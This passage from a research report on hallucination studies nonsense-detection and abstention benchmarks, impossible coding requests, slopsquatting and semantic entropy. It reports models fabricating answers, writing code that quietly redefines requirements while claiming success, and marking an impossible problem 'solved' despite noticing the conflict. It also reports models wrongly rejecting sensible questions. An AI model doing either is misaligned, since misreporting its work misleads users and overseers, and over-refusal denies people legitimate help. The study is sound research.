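| Category errors | 6 | 5 |

GPT-3 missed only one category error, a request for the volume of a square, which is a mistake people also make. These results are good evidence that the model could tell blatant nonsense from everyday questions when told to. It did much worse on questions about unknowable facts. For example, it replied "yo be real" when asked about Cleopatra's breakfast.

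The score for common facts slightly overstates the model's performance. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed the problem.

A more serious weakness was that GPT-3 called six of eight sensible control questions nonsense when they resembled the nonsense examples. None of these eight questions is in the table. One example asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 then rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" Another asked where rocks learn to play the piano, and GPT-3 rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" It answered five other controls correctly, including how many eyes a spider has, so it was not simply rejecting odd subjects. It seems to have learned partly from the meaning of the examples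 and partly from their wording.

Telling a model that some questions are nonsense also makes the task easier. Suppose one question in 10,000 is nonsense in ordinary text, and a crude cue, such as a mathematical term beside a politician's name, is 20 times as common in nonsense questions as in sensible ones. A question with that cue then has only a 0.2% chance of being nonsense. If the prompt implies that one question in three is nonsense, the chance rises to 91%. A model could therefore do well on the prompted test by using cues that would be nearly useless without the announcement. So a weaker version of Hofstadter's claim, that GPT-3 understood the concepts too poorly to object unprompted, could still be true.

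### Davis separates nonsense from ignorance

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) also noticed a flaw in rictic's instruction, since people may say something like "be real" to a meaningful question that they could hardly be expected to answer. He therefore told GPT-3 to answer if it knew the answer, to say "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it didn't know the answer, and to say "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense. His prompt included an example of each.

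GPT-3 replied "I don't know" to 14 of his 25 questions and "yo be real" to four. It answered the other seven, five of them correctly.

Davis judged that three of the four questions dismissed as nonsense were meaningful, such as whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand and whether the number of muses equals the number of planets in the solar system. The fourth, about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, is absurd, but it is closer to a false premise than to a category error because a man could in principle keep a lobster.

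Many of GPT-3's "I don't know" replies were to easy questions, such as whether someone can put a tomato on top of a driver's licence or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. GPT-3 also answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on both 7 and 8 April 2024, when only 8 April was right.

These results support Davis's suspicion that GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to some questions that were merely strange. Nearly all his questions were meaningful, so the results provide little evidence of how often GPT-3 recognised real nonsense. Davis concluded that it seemed to distinguish the three categories better than chance but not reliably, and he warned that the sample was very small.

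He also ran some of the questions with rictic's original prompt, which didn't mention "I don't know". The model again replied "yo be real" to the questions that had drawn that reply before, but it gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know". Permission to reject nonsense did not stop the model from fabricating when it didn't know the answer; for those questions, the prompt also had to offer "I don't know" as a reply.

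This evidence undermines Hofstadter's argument that fabricated answers show GPT-3 had no concepts, though it doesn't prove that GPT-3 had concepts in his sense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* points out that a small change of prompt may bring out an ability that another prompt misses. Hofstadter later took a very different view of the technology, as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records.

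### Plausible nonsense in professional language

Hofstadter's questions are a poor test of later models, whose training text probably includes his article and the debate that followed. People can also easily recognise his questions as absurd. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench instead uses nonsense that sounds professional. One question asks the model to explain "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases under heavy load, although the pylorus is the outlet of the stomach.

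The second version, BullshitBench v2 (2026), has 100 questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics, built with 13 techniques for making nonsense sound legitimate. The first version had 55 questions on general subjects. In a write-up of the results, Arena, a company that runs public comparisons of AI models, describes how three other language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each response:

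- Green means clear pushback, in which the model identifies the question as incoherent and declines to go along with it.
- Amber means that the model points out some problems but still engages with the premise.
- Red means that the model treats the question as valid and answers confidently.

The three judges agree about 80% of the time. The main score is the percentage of green responses. Across 88 configurations, which include the same model at different reasoning levels, it ranged from 2% to 91%.

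Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score. According to AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, Claude models took nine of the top ten places and Alibaba's Qwen took the other. Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, a multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 scored 67%, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 48%. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large scored 2%. These models date from early 2026 or before, so the scores don't describe the newest systems.

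Arena's figures suggest that OpenAI's and Google's models have improved considerably over the generations, although Arena concludes that they have not improved much. OpenAI rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4, and Google from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro. Google then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though some of that drop may be chance because there were only 100 questions. Anthropic's rise was larger, from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

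Larger models tended to do better, but with big exceptions. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and scored only 13%, while Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion and scored 78%. Arena infers that developers can train models to detect nonsense and that the ability doesn't come from size alone. This is plausible, although comparing finished models can't show which part of their training caused the difference in scores.

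Reasoning did not reliably help. Arena reports that it made models worse in several families, and suggests that training on reasoning encourages a model to solve whatever problem it receives. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* compares the average grades (red is 0, amber 1 and green 2) of 25 pairs of configurations that differ only in reasoning level. More reasoning raised the score in eight pairs, lowered it in eleven and made no significant difference in six. The average change was +0.04 for Claude models and −0.04 for the others, which is tiny on a two-point scale. Moonshot's Kimi models were an exception, with a fall of 0.27. These results suggest that reasoning does not reliably stop models from accepting nonsense, but they do not show that it generally makes the problem worse.

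### Noticing nonsense and telling the user

The critique's main objection is that BullshitBench conflates whether a model notices that a question is nonsense with whether it bluntly rejects it. The project's charts call the score a "detection rate", but judges are instructed to give zero to a response that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. A model that notices the problem and tries to help can therefore get the same grade as one that notices nothing.

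When a user asked Gemini 2.0 Flash about the "fiduciary intensity" of each paragraph in a board resolution, it replied that this was not a standard legal term but could be defined, and then built a framework for scoring it. All three judges gave the response a zero.

To estimate how common such replies are, the critique searched 8,000 responses for phrases such as "not a real concept". About 6% of the red responses (194 of 3,242) contained one. A further 19% contained words such as "metaphor" or "analogy", but these words were nearly twice as common in red responses as in green ones, so they are not good evidence that a model noticed the nonsense. Searching for phrases is a rough method, and it misses cases where a model noticed the problem but didn't mention it.

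A model can fabricate support for an impossible premise even when it can answer correctly about the same subject. *When models know better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes asking Gemini in an authoritative academic style about a circle with four corners. Gemini made up technical terms and equations to support the idea. When the author then asked directly about the same subject in the same conversation, it answered correctly. The author tried only three such prompts, all on one model, but the result resembles HAUNT's finding that models endorsed film scenes they had themselves labelled false.

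The critique is right that "detection rate" is the wrong name for the score, but correcting for the detections it found hardly changes the results. When the critique recalculated the scores with the 194 responses moved from red to amber, Anthropic's average rose from 1.352 to 1.364 and OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782, leaving the gap almost the same. DeepSeek's average rose more, but only by 0.055. Even when every "metaphor" and "analogy" was counted as a detection, which the critique regards as too generous, Anthropic stayed well ahead of OpenAI, by 1.382 to 0.860.

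Bias in the Claude judge doesn't explain Anthropic's lead either, because that judge gave Claude models slightly lower grades than the other two judges did. The GPT judge gave OpenAI's models higher grades, by 0.26 points. Models whose developers had, according to Anthropic, used Claude's outputs scored 0.65 on average, about the same as unrelated models, although the critique's author had suspected that training on those outputs gave some rival models an advantage.

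The critique offers response length as another explanation. Claude's responses average about 1,500 characters, against roughly 3,800 to 4,400 for other groups of models. The judges have to decide whether the answer dominates the pushback, so a long answer may count against a model. With more reasoning, Claude's responses became slightly shorter and other models' slightly longer. Pairs with larger increases in length tended to have larger drops in score.

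This evidence is weak. The correlation between the changes in length and score is −0.38, so length accounts for only about 14% of the variation in score changes, and with 25 pairs a correlation of that size could be due to chance. Causation may also run the other way, because a model that rejects a nonsensical question has less to write about than one that accepts it and has to explain an imaginary subject.

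One of the critique's own examples suggests that length alone doesn't cause a low score. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got full marks for a 3,299-character response to a meaningless legal question, because it began by stating that there was "zero attributable elasticity". With reasoning, it wrote 4,255 characters and got zero. The critique argues that the second response showed a deeper understanding of why the premise failed. But in that response the model called the prompt a "magnificent question" and offered to build an answer from psychology and signalling theory. The zero seems fair, because a reader would probably conclude that the question made sense.

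The word "refusal" also makes the successful responses sound blunter than they are. By the critique's own phrase count, only about 15% of Claude's green responses contained a direct refusal, and about 29% explicitly called something nonsense.

### Questions that a charitable reader could repair

People often ask confused questions for sensible reasons. Someone who asks how to calculate a garden's load-bearing capacity from its soil nutrients may be planning to build a shed, and needs to know about the soil's type, moisture and compaction instead. The user may have half remembered a loose connection, since peaty soil is rich in organic matter and supports weight badly. A model that only replies that the question is meaningless is correct but doesn't help this person, while a model that makes up a formula could cause the shed to sink.

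The best reply would say plainly that nutrients do not determine how much weight the ground can bear, then ask about the shed or explain how to check the soil. BullshitBench's instructions leave some room for such a reply if the correction is clear and prominent. The critique proposes a fairer test, with one score for whether the model recognised the problem and another for whether it clearly told the user. A third score, for whether it helped with the likely purpose of the question, would distinguish a useful correction from a bare rejection.

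Hiding a correction in a helpful answer is also risky. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to users' factual errors in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. When the models pushed back, they tended to use indirect wording and mix in affirmation, and they were more indirect in Hindi and Yoruba than in the other languages. An experiment with 300 people suggested that ambiguous pushback may fail to correct or prevent misconceptions. The same problem probably applies to nonsense questions, which the study did not cover, when a model briefly mentions that a term is not standard and then uses it for a page.

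This gives BullshitBench a good reason to grade the answer the user receives rather than what the model may have detected. Even according to the critique, this approach is defensible, especially in medicine. If a patient asks about the dose for a meaningless diagnosis, briefly mentioning that doctors don't use the term does little good if the model then gives a treatment plan.

How much repair is appropriate depends on the question. The stomach-based calibration of databases has no likely meaning, so a model can only reject it and perhaps offer general help with databases under heavy load. Another BullshitBench question is how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. A company could in principle test whether the design of its invoices affects its sales, so this question is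 not a category error, though AI Productivity calls it "pure gibberish". The sensible reply is that any effect is probably too small to detect, and that without an experiment nobody could separate it from everything else that affects earnings.

Metaphors and new terms make the judgement harder. "Technical debt", the future work that programmers create by taking shortcuts, would have looked like a category error to anyone who had never heard the phrase. Gemini's framework for "fiduciary intensity" might be what a lawyer wants if they coined the term and asked for help defining it, but it would mislead a client who believes that courts already measure it. When it's unclear which kind of user wrote the prompt, the model can state that the term is not an established measure and ask what the user means by it.

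All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a model that objected to every unfamiliar combination of words would score 100%, even though it would be useless to the lawyer. None of the critique's seven recommendations is to add sensible questions as controls. These could include real but odd-sounding terms, deliberate metaphors and questions that use the same vocabulary as the nonsense. Controls are necessary because models can also reject sensible questions, as GPT-3 did when it refused to explain why Hawaii has so many rainbows.

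## Tasks that cannot be done

A request can make sense and still be impossible to carry out. A programmer might ask for a function that meets two contradictory requirements, or for code that uses a package nobody has published. A model can still produce something that looks like what the programmer asked for.

What a good response would be depends on why the task is impossible:

| Problem | Example | Good response |
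|---|---|---|
| The requirements contradict each other | Always take locks A and B in the same order, while one thread takes A first and another takes B first | Point out the contradiction and ask which requirement to drop |
| The task conflicts with a theorem | Write a program that makes every file smaller without losing data | Explain why no such program can exist and offer one that shrinks most ordinary files |
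| Information is missing | Work out a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram | Ask how much the dog weighs |
| The task depends on something that doesn't exist | Use the Rust package serde_ultra to convert data to JSON | Say that there seems to be no such package and suggest serde, which is real |

The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from *Refusing the Impossible*, the study of programming requests mentioned earlier.

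A task that conflicts with a theorem is also contradictory, but finding the contradiction takes a proof. The proof that no lossless compressor can shrink every file is short. There are eight possible three-bit files and only seven shorter ones, counting the empty file. If all eight shrank, at least two would compress to the same file, and no program could determine which original to restore.

*Refusing the Impossible* calls impossibilities of this kind absolute because they hold in every language and at every time. It calls a missing package a relative impossibility because somebody could publish it tomorrow. It also counts a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a logic problem, as a relative impossibility, but this example fits less well. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists, so the honest reply is that the question is open.

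When a task's requirements contradict each other, a model can often do more than refuse. *FlowEdit* (2026) argues that a mathematical problem with conflicting conditions typically has several solutions, because each consistent subset of the conditions defines a problem with its own answer. A model could list these solutions. If it gave only one without mentioning the conflict, the user would think it had met every condition.

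### Impossible programming requests

*Refusing the Impossible* combines 270 impossible requests with 91 solvable controls. Each control is an impossible request changed just enough to make it solvable, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. The researchers gave all 361 prompts to 17 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters.

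Claude Opus 4.6 judged each response using a note that explained why the request was impossible. It agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 sampled responses. If a model said the task was impossible but wrote the code anyway, the response counted as a hallucination.

The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. The other 15% were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

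Models wrongly refused the solvable controls in only one of 1,547 responses, so the models that refused most were not rejecting everything. About 5% of the control responses contained a hallucination, so models also invent things when a real solution exists.

### Why larger models did better on theorems

The researchers divided most of the requests into those involving theoretical impossibilities, such as violations of theorems and contradictory requirements, and those involving plausible things that don't exist, such as packages, compiler options and language features. Larger models hallucinated less on both kinds, but the improvement was much greater on the theoretical impossibilities.

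| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Non-existent packages and features | Non-existent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or fewer | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A likely reason is that textbooks, lectures and forums repeatedly explain the famous impossibility results, and one principle covers many requests. A model that has learned why no program can shrink every file can apply that reasoning to a new request for such a program. But hardly any text says that a particular package does not exist, so a model has to infer this from never having seen the name.

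That inference is weak when there are so many real packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that the npm registry alone has about 4.2 million names, so an unfamiliar name could easily belong to a real package that the training text barely mentions. Java's standard library is a smaller, documented set, which may be why models invented Java interfaces much less often than npm packages. But the number of names isn't the whole explanation, because models fabricated Rust packages nearly as often as npm packages even though Rust's registry is far smaller.

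Models fabricated less often when the flaw in a request was visible. They fabricated on 14% of requests that misspelled a real package name, compared with 94% of requests with invented npm names that looked correct.

The effect of size is less certain than it appears from the table. The four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024 and the five largest from 2025 or 2026, so better training methods may explain much of the improvement. The researchers also ran the smaller models in a compressed form that can reduce quality. The fairest comparison is between two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which share a training recipe. The 120-billion-parameter version hallucinated on 26% of theoretical impossibilities and 80% of non-existent things, compared with 30% and 79% for the 20-billion version. This supports the claim that size does little to reduce hallucinations about invented names, but the benefit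 for theorems is small too.

The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, fabricated on all 22 requests for non-existent npm and Rust packages. MiniMax-M3 did so on half of them. PhantomBench's results on invented terms and events also did not improve steadily with model size.

### Counting distinct values in fixed memory

One request in the benchmark comes from someone learning C++ who wants a program that counts the exact number of distinct values in a data stream. The program may use only O(1) memory, a fixed amount regardless of how many distinct values there are.

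No program can do this. Suppose a program has two bits of memory, which can be in four states. Three possible values, a, b and c, can form eight different sets, so at least two of those sets must leave the memory in the same state. If the two sets differ in size, the program's count is already wrong for one of them. If they are the same size, they might be {a, b} and {a, c}. When b arrives next, the correct count stays at 2 for {a, b} but rises to 3 for {a, c}. The memory is in the same state in both cases, so the program gives the same answer for both and is wrong in one.

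The same argument works for any fixed amount of memory. With n possible values there are 2ⁿ sets, so an exact counter needs at least n bits to distinguish them.

Code presented as a solution to the problem can still look convincing. The model might store every value in a hash set, a standard structure for detecting duplicates, and write in a comment that memory use is constant. The count would be correct, so a test of the output would pass, but memory use would keep growing. Or the model might mark each value in a fixed-size array of bits and describe the count as exact, although two values can share a bit and be counted as one.

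Real responses in the study redefined the requirement in a similar way. One request asked for the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", an invented algorithm that supposedly indexes a string in O(1) space. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss described the method, credited it to a mixture of real and invented authors, and took O(1) space to mean constant space on top of the stored data. All 17 models hallucinated on this request.

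An honest reply would be that counting distinct values exactly takes memory that grows with their number, followed by a question about what the learner can give up. A hash set gives an exact count if there is enough memory. If an estimate will do, HyperLogLog can count billions of distinct values in about 12 kilobytes, with a typical error of around 0.8%. An exact count is also possible in little memory if the range of values is small and known in advance. For example, single bytes have only 256 possible values, so 256 bits are enough to record which ones have appeared.

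### Missing warnings and routine requests

In 66% of the hallucinations, the model gave no caveat. In another 19%, it warned that something might not exist or might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. In 13%, it solved a different task without saying so. These shares are approximate, because the judge's labels for the type of behaviour matched the human labels only 67% of the time.

Warnings were more common among the better models. They appeared in 29% of hallucinations from the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, but in only 4% of those from CodeLlama and CodeGemma, two of the oldest models. The researchers suggest that models learn to detect suspect requests before they learn to adjust their responses.

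Ordinary testing would miss many of the fabrications. In 43% of them, the code could run, and only a comment, a name or the explanation was false. For example, gpt-oss 120B supported an impossible guarantee about processor memory with an invented quotation from Intel's manual. In another 47%, the code used something that doesn't exist and would fail before it ran.

The wording of a request also affected how often models hallucinated. The researchers placed each task in one of ten templates. Models hallucinated 64% of the time when the template presented the task as an example for internal documentation, 44% when it was a quick question, and 43% when it came from a learner. Requests that mentioned a deadline or an instruction from a manager fell in between, so social pressure doesn't seem to be the main cause. A documentation request implies that the thing already exists and works, which leaves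 less room than a question does to answer that the task can't be done.

This suggests that routine phrasing is a trigger, but each task appeared in only one template, so differences between the tasks could explain some of the gap. The plausible range for the gap is also wide, from 8 to 34 points. Adjusting for the type of task did not change the order of the templates. Giving a model the same task in all ten templates would test the effect of phrasing directly.

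### When someone registers an invented package

An invented package name can become a security risk because anyone can publish on registries such as npm and PyPI. An attacker asks models for code, collects the non-existent packages they recommend, and publishes malicious software under one of those names. If a model later recommends the same name to a programmer, the programmer who installs it downloads the attacker's software. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

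An attacker needs invented package names that models suggest by themselves, so the 94% rate for npm packages doesn't measure this risk, because users supplied the names in those prompts. Churilov looked for such names by giving about 40,000 ordinary programming prompts to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names the models mentioned did not exist. An earlier study with the same prompts found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024, so the best commercial models have hardly improved, while the one open model in the new test now does about as well as they do.

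All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. About half of these names differ from a real package's name by a single character.

Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names had appeared on a registry about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or people trying to block attackers may have registered some of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The npm registry now holds 13 of these names itself, which should stop attackers from reusing them.

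Checking that a package exists catches many invented names, but it fails once an attacker has registered the name, or when the name happens to match an unrelated package. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but the real pywfm is a machine-learning tool from 2015.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) adds a classifier that looks for suspicious features in a package's name and registry record. In its test of smaller coding models, half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have passed them. But some of these may not be hallucinations, because the flagged names include "pil" and "faiss", which programmers correctly use to import well-known packages that have different names on PyPI. Such names are dangerous only in an install command, which is why Churilov excluded such imports.

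### Missing information and reasoning training

AbstentionBench covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and made three more, giving over 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. They sorted the questions into six groups:

- The answer is unknown.
- The premise is false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
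- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

The new datasets consist of questions from popular mathematics and science tests with everything before the final question deleted. A problem about a shopping trip might be reduced to the question of how much money was left.

The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Llama 3.1 family, and measured how often each one abstained when it should. It counted answers with caveats as abstentions, which is a broader definition than this report uses. No model did well across all the datasets. Within the Llama family, increasing the size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed the average result.

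The most surprising result was that two reasoning models abstained less often than the ordinary models they came from. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by an average of 24% in the reasoning versions, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The reasoning models often invented the missing information instead.

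Because each pair shares a starting model, this is better evidence about reasoning training than a comparison of unrelated products. Giving s1.1 more tokens to reason with also raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for o1 were mixed. The judge, a small Llama model, was right about 88% of the time, enough to detect a large fall but not to rank similar models.

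Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the reward used in training is the cause. Reasoning training typically rewards a model for reaching a correct answer that a program can check. If every training problem has an answer, training never rewards the model for saying that a problem can't be solved. In checkpoints from another model, Tülu 3, abstention fell after the stage that used such rewards, which supports this explanation. But abstention on questions with missing background had already fallen sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned from example conversations, so the reward isn't the only cause.

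The reasoning models' working often included doubts, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) and *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) also report that models can internally represent a problem as unsolvable without stating this in their output.

### Newer tests of reasoning models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the reasoning models. This broadly confirms AbstentionBench's result with more pairs of models, though part of the difference could come from reasoning models answering more of the solvable questions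 correctly.

The reasoning models also tended to write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. They needed at most about a quarter of that text to identify the missing information. In an experiment, 83 people took about the same time on both kinds of question and abstained more accurately than the models.

Long reasoning can prevent a model from answering. In *Refusing the Impossible*, MiniMax-M3 used its full allowance of 16,384 tokens without answering on 28 of the 361 prompts, eight of which were solvable. It still failed to answer five of the 28 when allowed 131,072 tokens. Yet this model had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, so long reasoning doesn't always lead to fabrication. BullshitBench also found no consistent harm from reasoning on nonsense questions.

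The leading models of late 2025 often failed to identify faults in research-level mathematics problems. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 99 faulty problems that mathematicians submitted for a benchmark and reviewers rejected. Some contained contradictions or lacked necessary assumptions, and others had no unique answer. Most of the faults were not planted to trick a model, so they are probably closer to users' mistakes than planted faults would be. All eleven models tested had reasoning switched on, and none identified the fault more than half the time. GLM-5 scored 49%, GPT-5 43%, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Qwen3-235B 3%.

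Newer models can do much better, at least in engineering. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable version and one with a detail changed to make it impossible. The models had to finish with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible versions without being warned that problems might be faulty. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two.

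Skill at solving problems didn't fully predict how often models rejected impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 solvable problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible versions, four times as many as Opus 4.8. The study shows that a model can be good at solving problems and also reliably reject impossible ones. This doesn't contradict AbstentionBench, because the study didn't compare reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts.

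Three other recent Claude models failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems, but they mentioned the fault in all 12. One problem described a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The beam's left end should lift by a calculated 3.49 mm, but the problem included a gauge reading that showed it moving down by 2.84 mm. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the conflict, ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and marked it "solved". Software that reads only the status, and not the whole reply, would miss the warning.

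Telling models that a problem may be unsolvable helps them flag unsolvable problems but can make them worse on solvable ones. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested six open models on 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, in up to three languages. When simply told to solve the problem step by step, even the two most cautious models flagged only about a quarter of the unsolvable ones. Telling the models they could call a problem unsolvable raised that share sharply for every model, but some also rejected more solvable problems, especially outside English. Yang and Wang had a similar result when they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked four models to explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three solved fewer valid ones.

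Abstention can again reflect general caution. When *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice science questions, abstention rose by only about five percentage points on average across eight current models. One of the most advanced models, which the study calls ChatGPT Astra, abstained on 63% of the questions even when the correct option was present.

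Reasoning training can make models better at abstaining, rather than worse, if it includes problems with no answer and rewards abstaining on them. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several small reasoning models, rewarding correct answers and correct abstentions and penalising further reasoning once a model had established whether information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer solvable questions. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also used reinforcement learning to reward abstention and useful clarification, and its 3-billion-parameter model matched or beat much larger ones on unanswerable questions.

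## Different answers to the same prompt

Readers can rarely tell from a single fluent reply that a model has made something up, but asking again may expose it. When Kalai and colleagues repeated their questions to DeepSeek-V3, it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered two or three, although the word has only one. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

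The birthdays varied because many invented details fit the sentence equally well. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, ten sampled answers will all be different 88% of the time. Answers vary less when the model knows the fact, because it has few plausible alternatives. If a model gives "Canberra" a 98% probability as the capital of Australia, ten sampled answers will all be "Canberra" 82% of the time.

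Instability is therefore a symptom of fabrication rather than a type of prompt. Readers can see it only by comparing several answers to the same question. It also depends on the settings, since at a temperature of zero a model will normally repeat the same birthday even though it is invented.

The letter count is a less typical case. Few numbers are plausible answers, so the model's replies looked fairly consistent although every one was wrong.

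Answers can also vary when nothing is wrong. A user who asks for a prime number or a short story title should expect different replies on different tries. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot may reveal a different object each time the user regenerates its last reply, because of how it plays the game. Varying answers suggest fabrication only when the question has one correct answer.

### Measuring disagreement

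SelfCheckGPT, a method that Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, uses this inconsistency to look for false statements in longer answers. It samples several more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support each sentence of the original. If a biography gives a botanist's birthplace as Leeds, but the other samples give Cork, Boston and Delhi, the sentence about Leeds is suspect.

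The method needs neither an encyclopaedia nor access to the model's token probabilities, so it works on chatbots that show only their text. Manakul and colleagues tested it on biographies written by GPT-3 and found that it detected false sentences better than methods that used those probabilities.

Semantic entropy turns the disagreement into a number. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* in 2024. The procedure has three steps:

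- Sample several answers to the same prompt.
- Put answers that mean the same thing into one group.
- Estimate the probability p of each group and calculate −Σ p log p, the sum over all the groups of −p times the logarithm of p.

Grouping matters because one answer can have many wordings. "3 July", "July 3rd" and "He was born on the third of July" should count as agreement. The usual rule is that two answers belong together if each implies the other. "30 September" implies "sometime in autumn", but the reverse isn't true, so they go into different groups. Grouping must also take the question into account. "03-07" means 3 July in the day-month format that Kalai and colleagues requested, but an American reader might take it as 7 March.

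Suppose ten sampled answers fall into four groups, of four, three, two and one. The estimated probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and with natural logarithms the calculation is

0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. An entropy of 1.28 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 3.6 answers. The table compares this with other ways ten answers could divide.

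| Ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Nine and one | 0.33 |
| Five and five | 0.69 |
| Four, three, two and one | 1.28 |
| All different | 2.30 |

The entropy measured from ten answers can't exceed 2.30, however uncertain the model is. An even spread over 365 dates has an entropy of 5.90, so a small sample can greatly underestimate the true value. This matters little if the aim is only to flag doubtful answers, since 2.30 is already a clear warning.

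Temperature changes the score too. If the four probabilities above belong to single-token answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes them to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 and reduces the entropy to 1.08. Scores from different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable.

Abstentions need separate treatment because entropy doesn't distinguish them from answers. If a model replies "I don't know" six times out of ten and gives a different date each of the other four times, the entropy is 1.23, almost the same as in the worked example, where every reply names a date.

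Farquhar and colleagues reported that semantic entropy identified wrong answers better than entropy calculated from the exact wording, across several sets of questions and several models of the time, including Llama 2, which is now old. They designed the method to detect what they called confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. They excluded cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data were wrong.

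More recent work has adapted the idea. The double-checking method that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 compares only two answers, and *OSCAR* applied a similar comparison to a diffusion language model.

### Wrong answers that do not vary

The main weakness of all these methods is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it has learned a popular misconception, ten samples may all repeat it and score zero for disagreement. Invented details can also be consistent, even between models from different companies, like the package names that all five models in Churilov's test made up.

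*HACK* (October 2025) sorts hallucinations by how certain the model is and whether it contains the right answer.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

"Certainty" here refers to the model's probabilities, not its tone. An answer in the "informed hedging" group may contain no hedge. The birthdays probably belong in that group, although each reply was just a date.

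To find out what a model knows, the researchers asked it each question six times. They took one answer by always choosing the most probable token and sampled the other five at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the right answer as known if all six replies matched it, and as unknown if none did. The questions came from the factual datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

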